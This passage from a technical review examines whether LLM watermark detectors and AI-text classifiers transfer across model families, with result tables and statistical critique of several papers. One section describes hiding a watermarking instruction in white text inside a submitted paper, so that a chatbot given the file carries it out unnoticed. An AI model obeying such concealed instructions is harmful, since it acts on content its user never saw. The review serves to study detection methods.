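The shared layers contain part of the secret colouring rule. Without them, the network learned almost nothing useful from the same 10,000 labelled examples. This supports the earlier argument that a watermark based on several preceding tokens is hard to learn from examples alone. Real text might be somewhat easier to learn from than random sequences, since common phrases recur in it.

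The false-positive rates need more caution because they may not hold for other writing. The detection network wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of human web texts, even though the z thresholds were only 1 for GPT-2 and OPT and 3 for LLaMA. In theory, about 16% of unmarked texts should have a z above 1, so the low measured rate must reflect how this particular secret network coloured those human texts. Liu and colleagues did not report a rate for unmarked model output, but they print z-scores for four examples of it, and two of them, 1.13 and 1.85, are above 1.

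Publishing the detector does not directly reveal the colouring rule. The researchers tried to reconstruct the rule by training a new colouring network on the detector's answers, but their success fell to chance as the token window grew. However, anyone with the detector can edit a watermarked text until it passes as unmarked, so the method protects much better against forgery than against removal.

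### One encoder and decoder for several families

A detector trained jointly with its watermark can also work across tokenizers. Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks on OPT-1.3B in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*. The encoder takes the ten preceding tokens and the 20 most likely next tokens as input, and raises or lowers the raw score of each candidate. The decoder classifies the finished text as watermarked or not.

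Training adjusts both networks at once to make the watermark easier to detect while keeping the text close in meaning to an unmarked version. Choosing a single token has no useful gradient, so training replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of token embeddings. In the last stage, OPT also rewrites some of the watermarked texts before the decoder receives them, which trains both networks to handle paraphrasing. The unmarked examples come from OPT too, so the decoder cannot succeed in training just by recognising machine-written text.

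A converter lets the networks work with another model by turning that model's tokens back into text and splitting the text again with OPT's tokenizer. It does this for the encoder during writing and for the decoder during detection. The converted tokens don't always match the original ones. "Jointly" may become "joint" and "ly", or "der" may merge with the preceding "deco" to form "decoder". Across four tokenizers, the average similarity between the token sequences for the same sentences was 73.4%. ByteMark avoids this mismatch because bytes never split or merge.

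Wong and colleagues applied the networks to five other models without further training. The F1 scores here are for the watermarked class.

| Generator | F1, unedited | F1, synonyms replaced | F1, paraphrased | FPR, unedited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B (used in training) | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.916 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.945 | 1% |
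| Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.916 | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 1% |

The decoder works beyond the model it was trained on, but F1 scores make paraphrased text look easier to detect than it is. In a separate comparison at a 1% false-positive rate, the decoder caught 99% of unedited texts and 75% of paraphrased ones, while the green-list test caught 100% and 50%, respectively.

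Each F1 score also uses the best threshold for that test. If the decoder generally scored Llama2's text higher than Mistral's, each model would still get a good F1 with its own threshold, but a tester who didn't know which model wrote a text would have to use one threshold for both. The paper does not report results with a single threshold for all six models. Because the comparison texts were written by humans, the table also doesn't show how often the decoder flags unmarked output from the new models.

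The false-positive rate has no formula either, because the encoder does not raise a fixed share of tokens. That share averaged 38% to 43% in five collections on different subjects, with a standard deviation of at least 11 percentage points between texts.

The trained weights serve as the secret key. To give companies different watermarks, Wong and colleagues suggest adding a key-dependent adjustment and training the networks for another 5,000 steps. This made the watermark harder to forge, but the share of paraphrased texts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 75% to 53%. Companies with different versions would probably also need separate detectors. The cross-family results apply when every generator uses the same encoder, so they offer no way to detect a watermark that another company designed independently.

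## Does a watermark classifier trained on one model work on another?

The decoder that Wong and colleagues trained worked on new models because the same encoder had marked every model's text. A watermark classifier has neither the key nor a shared encoder. It can recognise a second model's watermark only if the regularities it learned from the first model also appear in the second model's text.

A classifier trained on one model's watermark is unlikely to work on a model from another family when the watermark uses a green list that never changes. The classifier can learn which of the first model's words are green, but if the second model has a different tokenizer, even the same key would make about half of those words red. The classifier would then find no more of the words it learned as green in the second model's watermarked text than in unmarked text. Two models that share both the key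 and the tokenizer would favour the same words, so a classifier should transfer much more easily between them.

A watermark that acts on whole words, letters or style does not depend on the tokenizer and might transfer to more models. Prompted watermarks are an example. Anyone who can prompt a model can add one by instructing the model to put a pattern in its answer.

### What a transfer test needs

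Researchers can test whether a classifier transfers by using four model families, say GPT-4o, Mistral, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek. Each family answers the same questions twice, once with the watermark and once without, at the same temperature and similar length. The researchers then train one classifier on each family and test it on all four, which gives 16 results. Four of these show how well the classifiers work on the family they were trained on, and the other 12 show how well they work on other families.

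A leave-one-family-out test adds a row to the grid. For each family, the researchers train a classifier on the other three and test it on the one left out. This is closer to practice, because a developer would collect text from every available model and then encounter a new one. The total number of training texts should be the same as in the single-family tests. Otherwise, an improvement could come from more text rather than more varied text.

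The test questions must be new to the classifier, and the threshold must be set on the training families, because no labelled text would be available from an unseen model. The researchers should report the true and false positive rates on the family left out of training separately. AUROC alone could hide a failure. A classifier might rank Mistral's watermarked answers above its unmarked ones and still flag nearly all of both, if Mistral's answers generally score higher than LLaMA's.

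As in training, the unmarked answers must come from the same models as the watermarked ones. In an experiment that shows why, *OpenMarkX* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa to separate LLaMA3-8B's text from human text, then tested it on text from other models, including two from the Qwen family. The classifier labelled 60% to 80% of their output as LLaMA3-8B's. If the LLaMA texts had carried a watermark, readers could have mistaken this result for evidence that a watermark classifier transfers to Qwen, although the classifier had mostly learned to recognise AI writing.

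Researchers have tested whether AI-text classifiers trained on one model work on others. *Detecting the Machine*, for instance, trained classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers from five other models without retraining. The same test for watermark classifiers would need a second set of answers from each model, generated with the watermark.

### One model writes the instruction, another follows it

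Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models*, report classifiers for GPT-4o, Mistral, LLaMA-3, DeepSeek and several other models, and state that their watermark generalises across architectures. Their method works as follows:

1. A *prompting model* receives the user's question and a fixed template. The template asks it to write an instruction for watermarking the answer, and suggests rare words, less common phrases that suit the topic, or subtle changes in sentence structure.
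2. A *marking model* receives the question and the instruction, and writes the watermarked answer.
3. The marking model also answers the question without the instruction, which gives the unmarked answer.
4. A classifier trains on both kinds of answer without seeing the instructions.

The questions came from templates filled with topics from ten subject areas, such as quantum computing, time management and alien encounters. Each experiment used 80% of the answers for training and 20% for testing.

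In the paper's example, GPT-4o answers "What are Genetic Algorithms in AI?" These algorithms solve problems by imitating evolution. The watermarking instruction is to use key terms such as "selection", "mutation", "crossover" and "fitness function". Both the watermarked and unmarked answers contain all four terms, since it would be hard to explain the subject without them. Even someone who had read the instruction could not identify the watermarked answer by looking for these terms.

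The two answers also differ in other ways. The unmarked one mentions chromosomes, while the watermarked one ends with a promise of "robust, scalable solutions in dynamic environments". A classifier can use such differences only if they recur in answers on other subjects.

Unlike the keyed watermarks described earlier, this one uses no secret key and gives no p-value. The prompting model generates the pattern for each question, and a person writing about genetic algorithms may well use every requested term.

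The pattern must still share something across questions, or the classifier could not learn it. Dasgupta and colleagues compared 300 instructions from the same prompting model and found them very similar in wording and structure, even on different topics. They think this consistency helps the classifier.

The classifier may instead recognise answers written under any additional instruction, since the unmarked answers were written without one. A third set of answers, written under a harmless instruction such as "explain this clearly and use precise terms", would have tested this, but the paper includes no such control. It also does not report matching the lengths of the answers.

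### How accurate the classifiers were

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote the instructions and answered 200 questions with and without the watermark. A BERT classifier labelled 95% of the test answers correctly. Mistral-7B then wrote both the instructions and 20,000 answers, on which a RoBERTa classifier reached 88.79% accuracy. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained one classifier on the combined datasets, its accuracy was 86%.

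The GPT-4o figure is much less precise than it looks. A fifth of 400 answers is 80, so 95% means 76 correct answers and four errors. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of test answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-4o, with p = 0.95 and n = 80, the interval runs from about 88% to 98%. For Mistral, with about 4,000 test answers, it runs from 87.8% to 89.7%. GPT-4o's true accuracy could therefore be close to Mistral's.

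The intervals account only for chance in which answers were in the test set, not for differences between training runs or classifier designs, which can be larger. In a later experiment where Mistral again wrote both the instructions and the answers, the RoBERTa classifier reached 96.54%, almost eight percentage points higher than before. The earlier classifier had extra layers and kept most of RoBERTa fixed during training, which may explain some of the gap.

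Mistral also wrote instructions for five other models:

| Model that wrote the answers | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 96% |
| Ministral-8B | 94.77% |
| GPT-4o | 84.17% |
| Gemma-7B | 81.02% |

Dasgupta and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower result to its smaller dataset, which was limited to 300 questions by restricted access to the model. The reported figure matches 101 correct answers out of 120, which gives an interval of about 77% to 90%. Other results in the paper give this explanation some support. Classifiers for Mistral and LLaMA-3 reached 86.67% and 88.33% with 300 questions, compared with 96.54% and 92.56% with thousands of answers. But GPT-4o reached 95% with only 200 questions when it wrote its own instructions, so dataset size cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may follow its own instructions more recognisably than Mistral's, or the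 change from BERT to RoBERTa may have mattered.

The suggested reason for Gemma's result is that some architectures follow such prompts less closely or vary more in their output. This doesn't seem to apply to the whole family, since the smaller Gemma-2B reached 93.66% accuracy when LLaMA-3 wrote the instructions and a LLaMA model served as the classifier. DeepSeek's accuracy also depended on the setup. It was 82.55% with Mistral's instructions and a RoBERTa classifier, and 87.71% with LLaMA-3's instructions and a LLaMA classifier. Both the instructions and the classifier changed, so it is unclear which made the difference.

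The perfect score for LLaMA-3 deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it. A classifier that makes no errors on thousands of answers has probably found something conspicuous, such as a stock phrase, unusual formatting or a mention of the watermark itself. Dasgupta and colleagues call their watermark imperceptible but report no test with human readers.

They also compared the strategies in the template, using 300 questions for each. With Mistral, accuracy was 80% for instructions about word choice, 72.5% for phrases related to the topic and 70% for sentence structure. With LLaMA-3, it was 81.67%, 75.83% and 82.5%. Instructions that combined the strategies had the highest accuracy with both models, 86.67% for Mistral and 88.33% for LLaMA-3. Each test had about 120 answers, so most of the differences between single strategies could be due to chance.

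### Does the signal generalise?

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of prompting and marking model. Their results with Mistral's instructions fit into the transfer grid like this:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on Mistral | Tested on LLaMA-3 | Tested on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.17% | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | 96.54% | – | – |
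| LLaMA-3 | – | – | 100% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 82.55% |
| The other three families | – | – | – | – |

The only results are on the diagonal, where each classifier is tested on the model it was trained on. High accuracy there means that a new classifier for each model can learn how that model responds to the instructions. These results don't test whether Mistral's classifier would recognise LLaMA-3's watermarked answers. LLaMA-3 might respond with rare words and Mistral with longer sentences, and each classifier would still score well on its own model even if it couldn't recognise the other's answers. The BERT results on OPT and Gemma described earlier have the same limitation.

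The merged dataset does not show whether a classifier trained on one model works on another, because the training data included both GPT-4o and Mistral. Also, at most 400 of its 20,200 answers (about 2%) came from GPT-4o, and the total suggests there may have been only 200. A classifier that was right 86.7% of the time on Mistral and guessed at random on GPT-4o would still have an overall accuracy of 86%.

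The fall from 88.79% to 86% is also hard to attribute to GPT-4o alone, because accuracy would still have been 87% if the merged classifier had mislabelled every GPT-4o answer but remained as accurate on Mistral. Its accuracy on Mistral must therefore have fallen too. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that detection works best when the classifier is tailored to one pair of models. That may be right, but the results of two experiments with Mistral alone differed by far more than this drop.

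The results do support the narrower conclusion that the instructions work across model families. Mistral wrote each instruction once, and each one changed the output of models from several developers in ways a classifier could learn. A company that builds on someone else's model, with no access to its probabilities, could use such instructions to add a watermark and train its own classifier to find it.

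### Copies and altered versions of a model

The experiments on altered models come closest to a transfer test. Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on a model's answers still worked after the model was modified. They fine-tuned each marking model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and responses. They also used distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers.

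| Instructions from | Original model | Student | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Mistral-7B v0.2 | 96.54% | 88.8% | 95.35% |
| Mistral | DeepSeek | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 82.55% | 79.43% | 92.83% |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-3-8B | TinyLlama-1.1B | 92.56% | 87.39% | 85.47% |
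| LLaMA-3 | Vicuna-7B | GPT-2 | 93.17% | 89.33% | 88.61% |
| LLaMA-3 | Qwen1.5-7B | GPT-2 | 89.24% | 86.53% | 83.69% |
| LLaMA-3 | Gemma-2B | GPT-2 | 93.66% | 88.56% | 87.21% |
| LLaMA-3 | DeepSeek | GPT-2 | 87.71% | 85.25% | 82.41% |

Fine-tuning a model lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. This suggests that ordinary changes to a model do not destroy the pattern, although each fine-tuned model still belongs to the family the classifier was trained on.

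Several students belong to a different family from their teacher, but their results don't properly test transfer because they were trained on their teachers' watermarked and unmarked answers. For example, accuracy was 88.61% with GPT-2 as the student and Vicuna, a model built on LLaMA, as the teacher. GPT-2 had learned to imitate the pattern that the classifier had learned to recognise, along with the rest of Vicuna's style. A test of transfer would use a model given the same instructions but never trained on the teacher's answers.

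Surprisingly, accuracy was ten points higher on answers from DeepSeek's Qwen student than on answers from DeepSeek itself. The paper doesn't explain why, but the difference between the two kinds of answer may be larger in the student's output.

### Prompted watermarks with a key

Other prompted watermarks use a key and a statistical test, so they need no classifier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tried four instructions:

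- Put an invisible space character after every word.
- Prefer words that begin with certain letters.
- Prefer words from a given list.
- Begin successive sentences with letters that spell a secret string.

The key determines the letters, words or string. To test for the preferred first letters, the tester computes the same z as for a green list, but γ is the share of words in ordinary English that begin with those letters. The count does not depend on the generator's tokenizer.

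A watermark classifier's success on another model depends on whether that model follows the instruction. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for two OpenAI models, measured on 500 watermarked and 500 human-written texts.

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible spaces | 100% | 100% |
| First letters of words | 0.6% | 99.0% |
| Word list | 32.0% | 93.0% |
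| First letters of sentences | 3.6% | 100% |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that conference organisers could hide a watermarking instruction in a submitted paper, for instance in white text, and then look for the watermark in the reviews. A reviewer who gave the whole file to any chatbot would pass on the instruction without noticing it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* that the machine-learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, as AI-written.

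That paper also tested 14 models on 500 questions, and compared watermarked answers with unmarked answers from the same model. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for some of these models.

| Model | First letters of sentences | First letters of words | Token list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 54.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
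| Qwen3-14B | 24.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Gemini sometimes overapplied the instructions. When it was told to favor certain first letters, its text had a perplexity of 67.6 under one scoring model, while most of the other models were below 9. DeepSeek's text stayed natural, but it largely failed to follow the same instruction. After Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to follow watermark instructions, the three rates rose to 98.5%, 99.6% and 94.1%.

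These differences make transfer tests harder to interpret. If a classifier trained on Gemini's answers failed on DeepSeek's, the reason might be that the watermark was very weak in DeepSeek's answers. A keyed test on the same answers would show how strong the watermark was in each family, and therefore how much a classifier could have found.

A watermark based on preferred first letters may also be the best candidate for a classifier that works across model families. If every text used the same letters, a classifier could learn to count them without the key, and the same letters would mark both Mistral's and LLaMA's text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues warn that someone who knows the scheme could easily work out the letters and forge the watermark. Neither study trained a watermark classifier, and the later one used a different key for each text, so a classifier would have no fixed set of letters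 to learn.

### Half of a transfer test

*Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained detector on new model families, but only on unmarked text. Its watermark, SAFESEAL, edits a finished answer. It keeps names, dates and similar details and replaces ordinary words with synonyms chosen by a keyed tournament. The detector is a RoBERTa network that receives both the text and the key, so it has more information than a watermark classifier. It was trained on 20,000 matching pairs of text and key and 20,000 pairs that did not match.

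After training on LLaMA-2's text, the detector classified 98.2% of that model's texts correctly. It wrongly flagged 7.3% of unmarked Mistral texts and 1.9% of unmarked DeepSeek texts. Because the test on these new families used only unmarked text, it doesn't show whether the detector could find the watermark in Mistral's answers.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the detector rejects other models' text partly because its style differs from that of the watermarked text the detector was trained on. If so, it might also reject *watermarked* Mistral text. But SAFESEAL edits every model's answers by the same method, which should help a detector work across models. The experiment that would test this is missing, but it would be simple to run because the software could watermark Mistral's answers with the LLaMA-2 key.

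In the same comparison, DeepTextMark, the synonym watermark described earlier, had an accuracy of 91.8% on LLaMA-2, but its detector wrongly flagged 90.2% of unmarked Mistral texts and 89.9% of unmarked DeepSeek texts. This would happen if the classifier had learned some feature of LLaMA-2's unmarked text and treated its absence as a watermark. However, the comparison may be unfair to rival methods. SynthID-Text's accuracy was only 50.5% even on LLaMA-2, although Wang and Li had detected almost all of its watermarked texts.

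Dang and colleagues also trained one detector on text from up to five models, each with its own key, and it was right 94% to 95% of the time. One detector can evidently work on several families when all of them are in its training data. This experiment was better balanced than the merged one with GPT-4o and Mistral, but it still didn't test the detector on a family that was absent from training.

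### Asking the provider for fresh examples

An auditor could collect new examples from each provider instead of relying on a classifier to transfer between models. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, assume that a provider lets an approved auditor switch its watermark on and off but keeps the key secret. The auditor first trains a small Qwen model on pairs of watermarked and unmarked texts, using 6,000 web passages as prompts. To check a suspicious text, the auditor gives its first 50 tokens to the provider's model and collects 16 watermarked and 16 unmarked continuations. The detector then measures which group the text resembles more closely, both in the Qwen model's representation and in the probabilities of its tokens.

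The method can recognise SynthID-Text without the key, which the classifier experiments described earlier did not try. The table shows its AUROC on web text similar to its training data and on OpenGen, a different collection.

| Watermark | Llama-3.1-8B, web text | OPT-6.7B, web text | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenGen | OPT-6.7B, OpenGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, new list for each context | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
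| Green list, fixed | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.924 |

Without the fresh examples, the trained Qwen model had to judge the text alone, and its average F1 score for SynthID-Text and another distribution-preserving watermark was more than 10% lower. One likely reason the examples help is that the provider's continuations use the same key and begin from the same words as the suspicious text, so the watermark pushes them towards some of the same choices.

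Wang and colleagues used separate training data for each combination of watermark and generator, so the similar results for Llama and OPT are not evidence that a detector trained on one model works on the other. Even with the same generator, a change of subject caused errors. The share of unwatermarked texts that the detector for Llama's SynthID-Text wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 21.5% when it was tested on OpenGen instead of web text.

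Some of the training may be unnecessary for strong watermarks. With an ordinary Qwen model that had not been trained on the watermark, the AUROC for the fixed green list fell by less than 0.04. An auditor might then need only fresh examples from a new provider and a suitable threshold. But if the auditor doesn't know which provider a text came from, they would have to repeat the procedure for every suspected model, and each repetition would add to the risk of a false positive.

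## Do classifiers of AI-written text recognise models they have not seen?

Researchers have systematically tested whether AI-text classifiers trained on one language model's output recognise another's, but such tests are still missing for watermark classifiers. An AI-text classifier can work on a new model if that model's writing is similar enough to the AI writing in its training data. It often does, but its performance depends heavily on whether the human writing and the subject stay the same when the model changes.

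### The first transfer grids

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a classifier on text from each of many language models and tested it on text from the others. No classifier worked on every model, but those trained on text from a medium-sized model could also recognise text from its larger version.

In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2024) used 43 open models from 11 families, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued the first ten words of web documents for up to 256 tokens. For each model, the researchers trained a DeBERTa classifier on 800 of the model's texts and 800 human texts, then tested the classifier on text from all 43 models. They averaged the AUROC over five training runs.

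Text from larger models was harder to recognise, especially for classifiers trained on small models. Training on a large model made classifiers better at recognising text from other large models but worse at recognising text from small ones. Antoun and colleagues suspect that their classifiers partly detected low-quality text, which would explain why text from better models was harder to recognise.

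A model's size affected how well classifiers recognised its text more than its family did. Text from GPT-2 and LLaMA models was slightly harder to recognise than text from similar-sized models in other families, but there was no clear pattern in how well classifiers trained on one family worked on another. The researchers' explanation is that most of these models were trained on all or part of The Pile, a public collection of text, along with pages from the web archive Common Crawl. Models from different developers may therefore have been trained on much of the same text.

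Most of the 43 models were base models, which continue a given text. In a smaller comparison that included chat models, classifiers trained on text from base models also did well on text from chat models. Classifiers trained on text from chat models did better on other chat models than on base models.

### Watermarked text in the same grid

Antoun and colleagues also used seven LLaMA and Llama 2 models to generate text with a green-list watermark (γ = 0.5, δ = 2). They trained classifiers on each model's watermarked or unmarked text, with human text as the negatives, and tested them on both kinds of text from all seven models. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for every combination of training and test text.

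This result shows that this watermark does not prevent an AI-text classifier from detecting a text. It is not evidence that a watermark classifier transfers between models, because classifiers trained without watermarked text also detected the watermarked texts.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a true watermark classifier to distinguish watermarked text from unmarked text by the same seven models. After training on about 11,000 texts, it classified 82.3% of 2,800 new ones correctly. The same design was only 54.5% accurate at distinguishing the text of ordinary models from that of quantised copies, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory, so it does not always find a difference between two sets of texts.

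This result is better than Singh and Zou's experiment would suggest, since their network could not recognise a green-list watermark well at δ = 2. One likely reason is that Antoun and colleagues had several times as many examples. LLaMA and Llama 2 also share a tokenizer. If all seven models used one key, they would have favoured the same tokens in the same contexts, and each model's texts would have helped the classifier learn the pattern in the others. The experiment doesn't test transfer to unseen models, because the training data included all seven.

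### A new model writing familiar kinds of text

In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on four commercial models from different families: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Their dataset has 3.46 million texts in eight languages and six domains, including news, novels and academic writing. The human texts date from before 2022. To produce an AI counterpart to a human text, a model summarised it in one sentence and then wrote a new text from the summary, so the two covered similar subjects.

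In the two-class task, the classifiers labelled a text as human or AI-written. The three-class task added a class for human texts that an AI had polished, expanded or condensed. The table shows the macro-F1 for multilingual versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with thresholds chosen on the training data.

| Classifier | Task | Familiar data | New generator | New domain | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
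| XLM-RoBERTa | Two classes | 99.95% | 99.19% | 94.76% | 96.62% |
| mDeBERTa | Two classes | 99.96% | 99.33% | 96.04% | 97.63% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Three classes | 94.40% | 88.85% | 73.01% | 69.12% |
| mDeBERTa | Three classes | 96.81% | 92.07% | 79.17% | 76.26% |

A new generator made almost no difference in the two-class task. This held when Wu and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the training data. mDeBERTa's macro-F1 was then 99.15% on new generators and 90.87% on new domains.

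The three-class task is harder partly because edited human text contains AI writing. The design may also have made new generators look harder to recognise than they are. Qwen-Max did all the polishing, expanding and condensing, whichever model wrote the AI texts. A classifier trained on DeepSeek's texts could therefore learn to associate Qwen's style with edited human text and DeepSeek's style with AI-written text, and would then tend to mislabel texts that Qwen wrote from scratch. Using several models for the editing would remove this cue.

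*Detecting the Machine* gives similar evidence for classifiers trained on a single model. It trained RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on 200 answers from each of five open models: TinyLlama, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. On questions like those in the training data, the AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993, compared with 0.999 for ChatGPT. A threshold that caught 95% of Llama 3.1's answers wrongly flagged only 3% of the human ones. All five models are small, with at most 13 billion weights, so the test does not show whether the classifier would do as well on the best commercial models.

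### Changing the prompt, the model or the dataset

When a detector fails on a new model, the prompts and subjects have often changed too. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested these changes separately in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four datasets: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. For every text, they had seven models write a counterpart with each of six kinds of prompt. They removed obvious giveaways, such as "Certainly!" and bullet points, then trained both a RoBERTa and a DeBERTa classifier on each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. In the tests, they changed one factor at a time.

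*A new prompt* usually made little difference, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when a prompt with three human-written examples appeared only in training or only in testing. This is probably because the examples gave the model human writing to imitate.

Classifiers usually had little trouble with text from a model they had not been trained on, but those trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's text. The model labelled DeepSeek is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model, so transfer between it and Llama is only a weak test of transfer between families.

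Accuracy fell most when classifiers were tested on a new dataset. Classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers to questions did better.

Wu and colleagues also found that a new domain reduced classifiers' performance more than a new generator did. A teacher might therefore do better with a classifier trained on student-style essays generated by several older models than with one trained on news articles generated by the newest model.

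### When the human writing changes

A new dataset also brings new human texts, and a classifier can fail on these even if it recognises every AI text. *Detecting the Machine* shows this in a test of the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers. The test used ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with AI answers written by Mistral-7B.

RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.974 on this test, but its accuracy was only 79.7%. It flagged almost all of the AI answers, so it must also have flagged about 41% of the human ones. DeBERTa's accuracy was 57.3%, which means it flagged about 85% of the human answers.

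On ELI5 answers from the five other models, DeBERTa's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing, compared with 0.876 on Mistral's answers to the same kind of question. The classifier's scores probably explain the drop. If it gives nearly all AI answers and 85% of human answers scores very close to 1, only tiny differences determine their order. If that order were random, the AUROC would be 0.15 + 0.85/2, or about 0.58.

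*Detecting the Machine* attributes this failure to a change of domain, but about 69% of the original human and ChatGPT pairs came from the same Reddit forum, so the subject can't have changed much. The two datasets may differ in how their makers selected or formatted the human answers, which would be another case of the shortcuts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found. Other encoders did better with the same change. ELECTRA, for example, which Google designed to spot replaced words, had an AUROC between 0.910 and 0.968 on ELI5 answers from the five models.

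RoBERTa still ranked most AI answers above human ones, as measured by AUROC, so a new threshold could correct much of its problem. Setting that threshold requires only human texts from the new source, which are usually easier to collect than examples from every new AI model.

### Miss rates need false positive rates beside them

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* trained classifiers on two public datasets, PAN and COLING, using 30 features of each text, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of parts of speech and how much the text shrinks when compressed. It then tested the best classifier from each dataset on texts from models released after both datasets. Some of the results are less encouraging than they first appear, because a classifier that flags nearly everything will also catch most texts from a new model.

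| Generator | Number of texts | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

The COLING classifier's seemingly much better results on GPT-5.2 are less informative than the PAN classifier's, because the COLING classifier flags most human texts too. On 10,000 test texts from its own dataset, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%. The PAN classifier wrongly flagged 6% of the human texts in its own dataset. It missed about 177 GPT-5.2 texts and only eight from DeepSeek, a difference far too large to be chance.

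PAN's training data included text from GPT-4o, so the classifier did worst on a newer model from a family it had been trained on. However, the researchers do not report using the same prompts for all three generators, so a difference in subject or length could explain part of the gap.

The COLING classifier's errors show that it relied on layout, which a user can change by adding line breaks. The AI texts it correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly cleared had a median of 17.

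The study's tests across datasets are not good evidence of transfer either, because the classifiers did little or no better than a detector that flagged every text as AI-written. Classifiers trained on COLING had F1 scores of 78% to 83% on PAN, which the researchers suggest may reflect COLING's greater variety. About 64% of the PAN test texts are AI-written, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 78%. Classifiers trained on PAN scored 67% to 77% on COLING, where flagging everything would give about 77%.

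### Transfer within the OpenAI and Anthropic families

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing classifiers at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. David trained RoBERTa on one model at a time and tested it on other models from the same company. The texts were scientific writing and short stories, plus news for the OpenAI models, and each result is an average over ten training runs. The first table shows the share of texts from OpenAI's models that the classifiers detected.

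| Classifier trained on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's texts worked well on GPT-4o's but caught only 22% of o4-mini's. A classifier trained on o4-mini's texts caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. David had about 4,000 labelled examples per domain for GPT-3.5 and only 800 for o4-mini, so the first classifier's failure on o4-mini can't have been due to a lack of training data.

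Age is only part of the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month, but the GPT-4.1 classifier missed a quarter of o4-mini's texts, while the o4-mini classifier did as well on GPT-4.1's texts as the GPT-4.1 classifier did.

The results for Anthropic's Claude models have a different pattern:

| Classifier trained on | Opus 3 | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
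| Opus 3 | 85% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 58% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Sonnet 4 | 48% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

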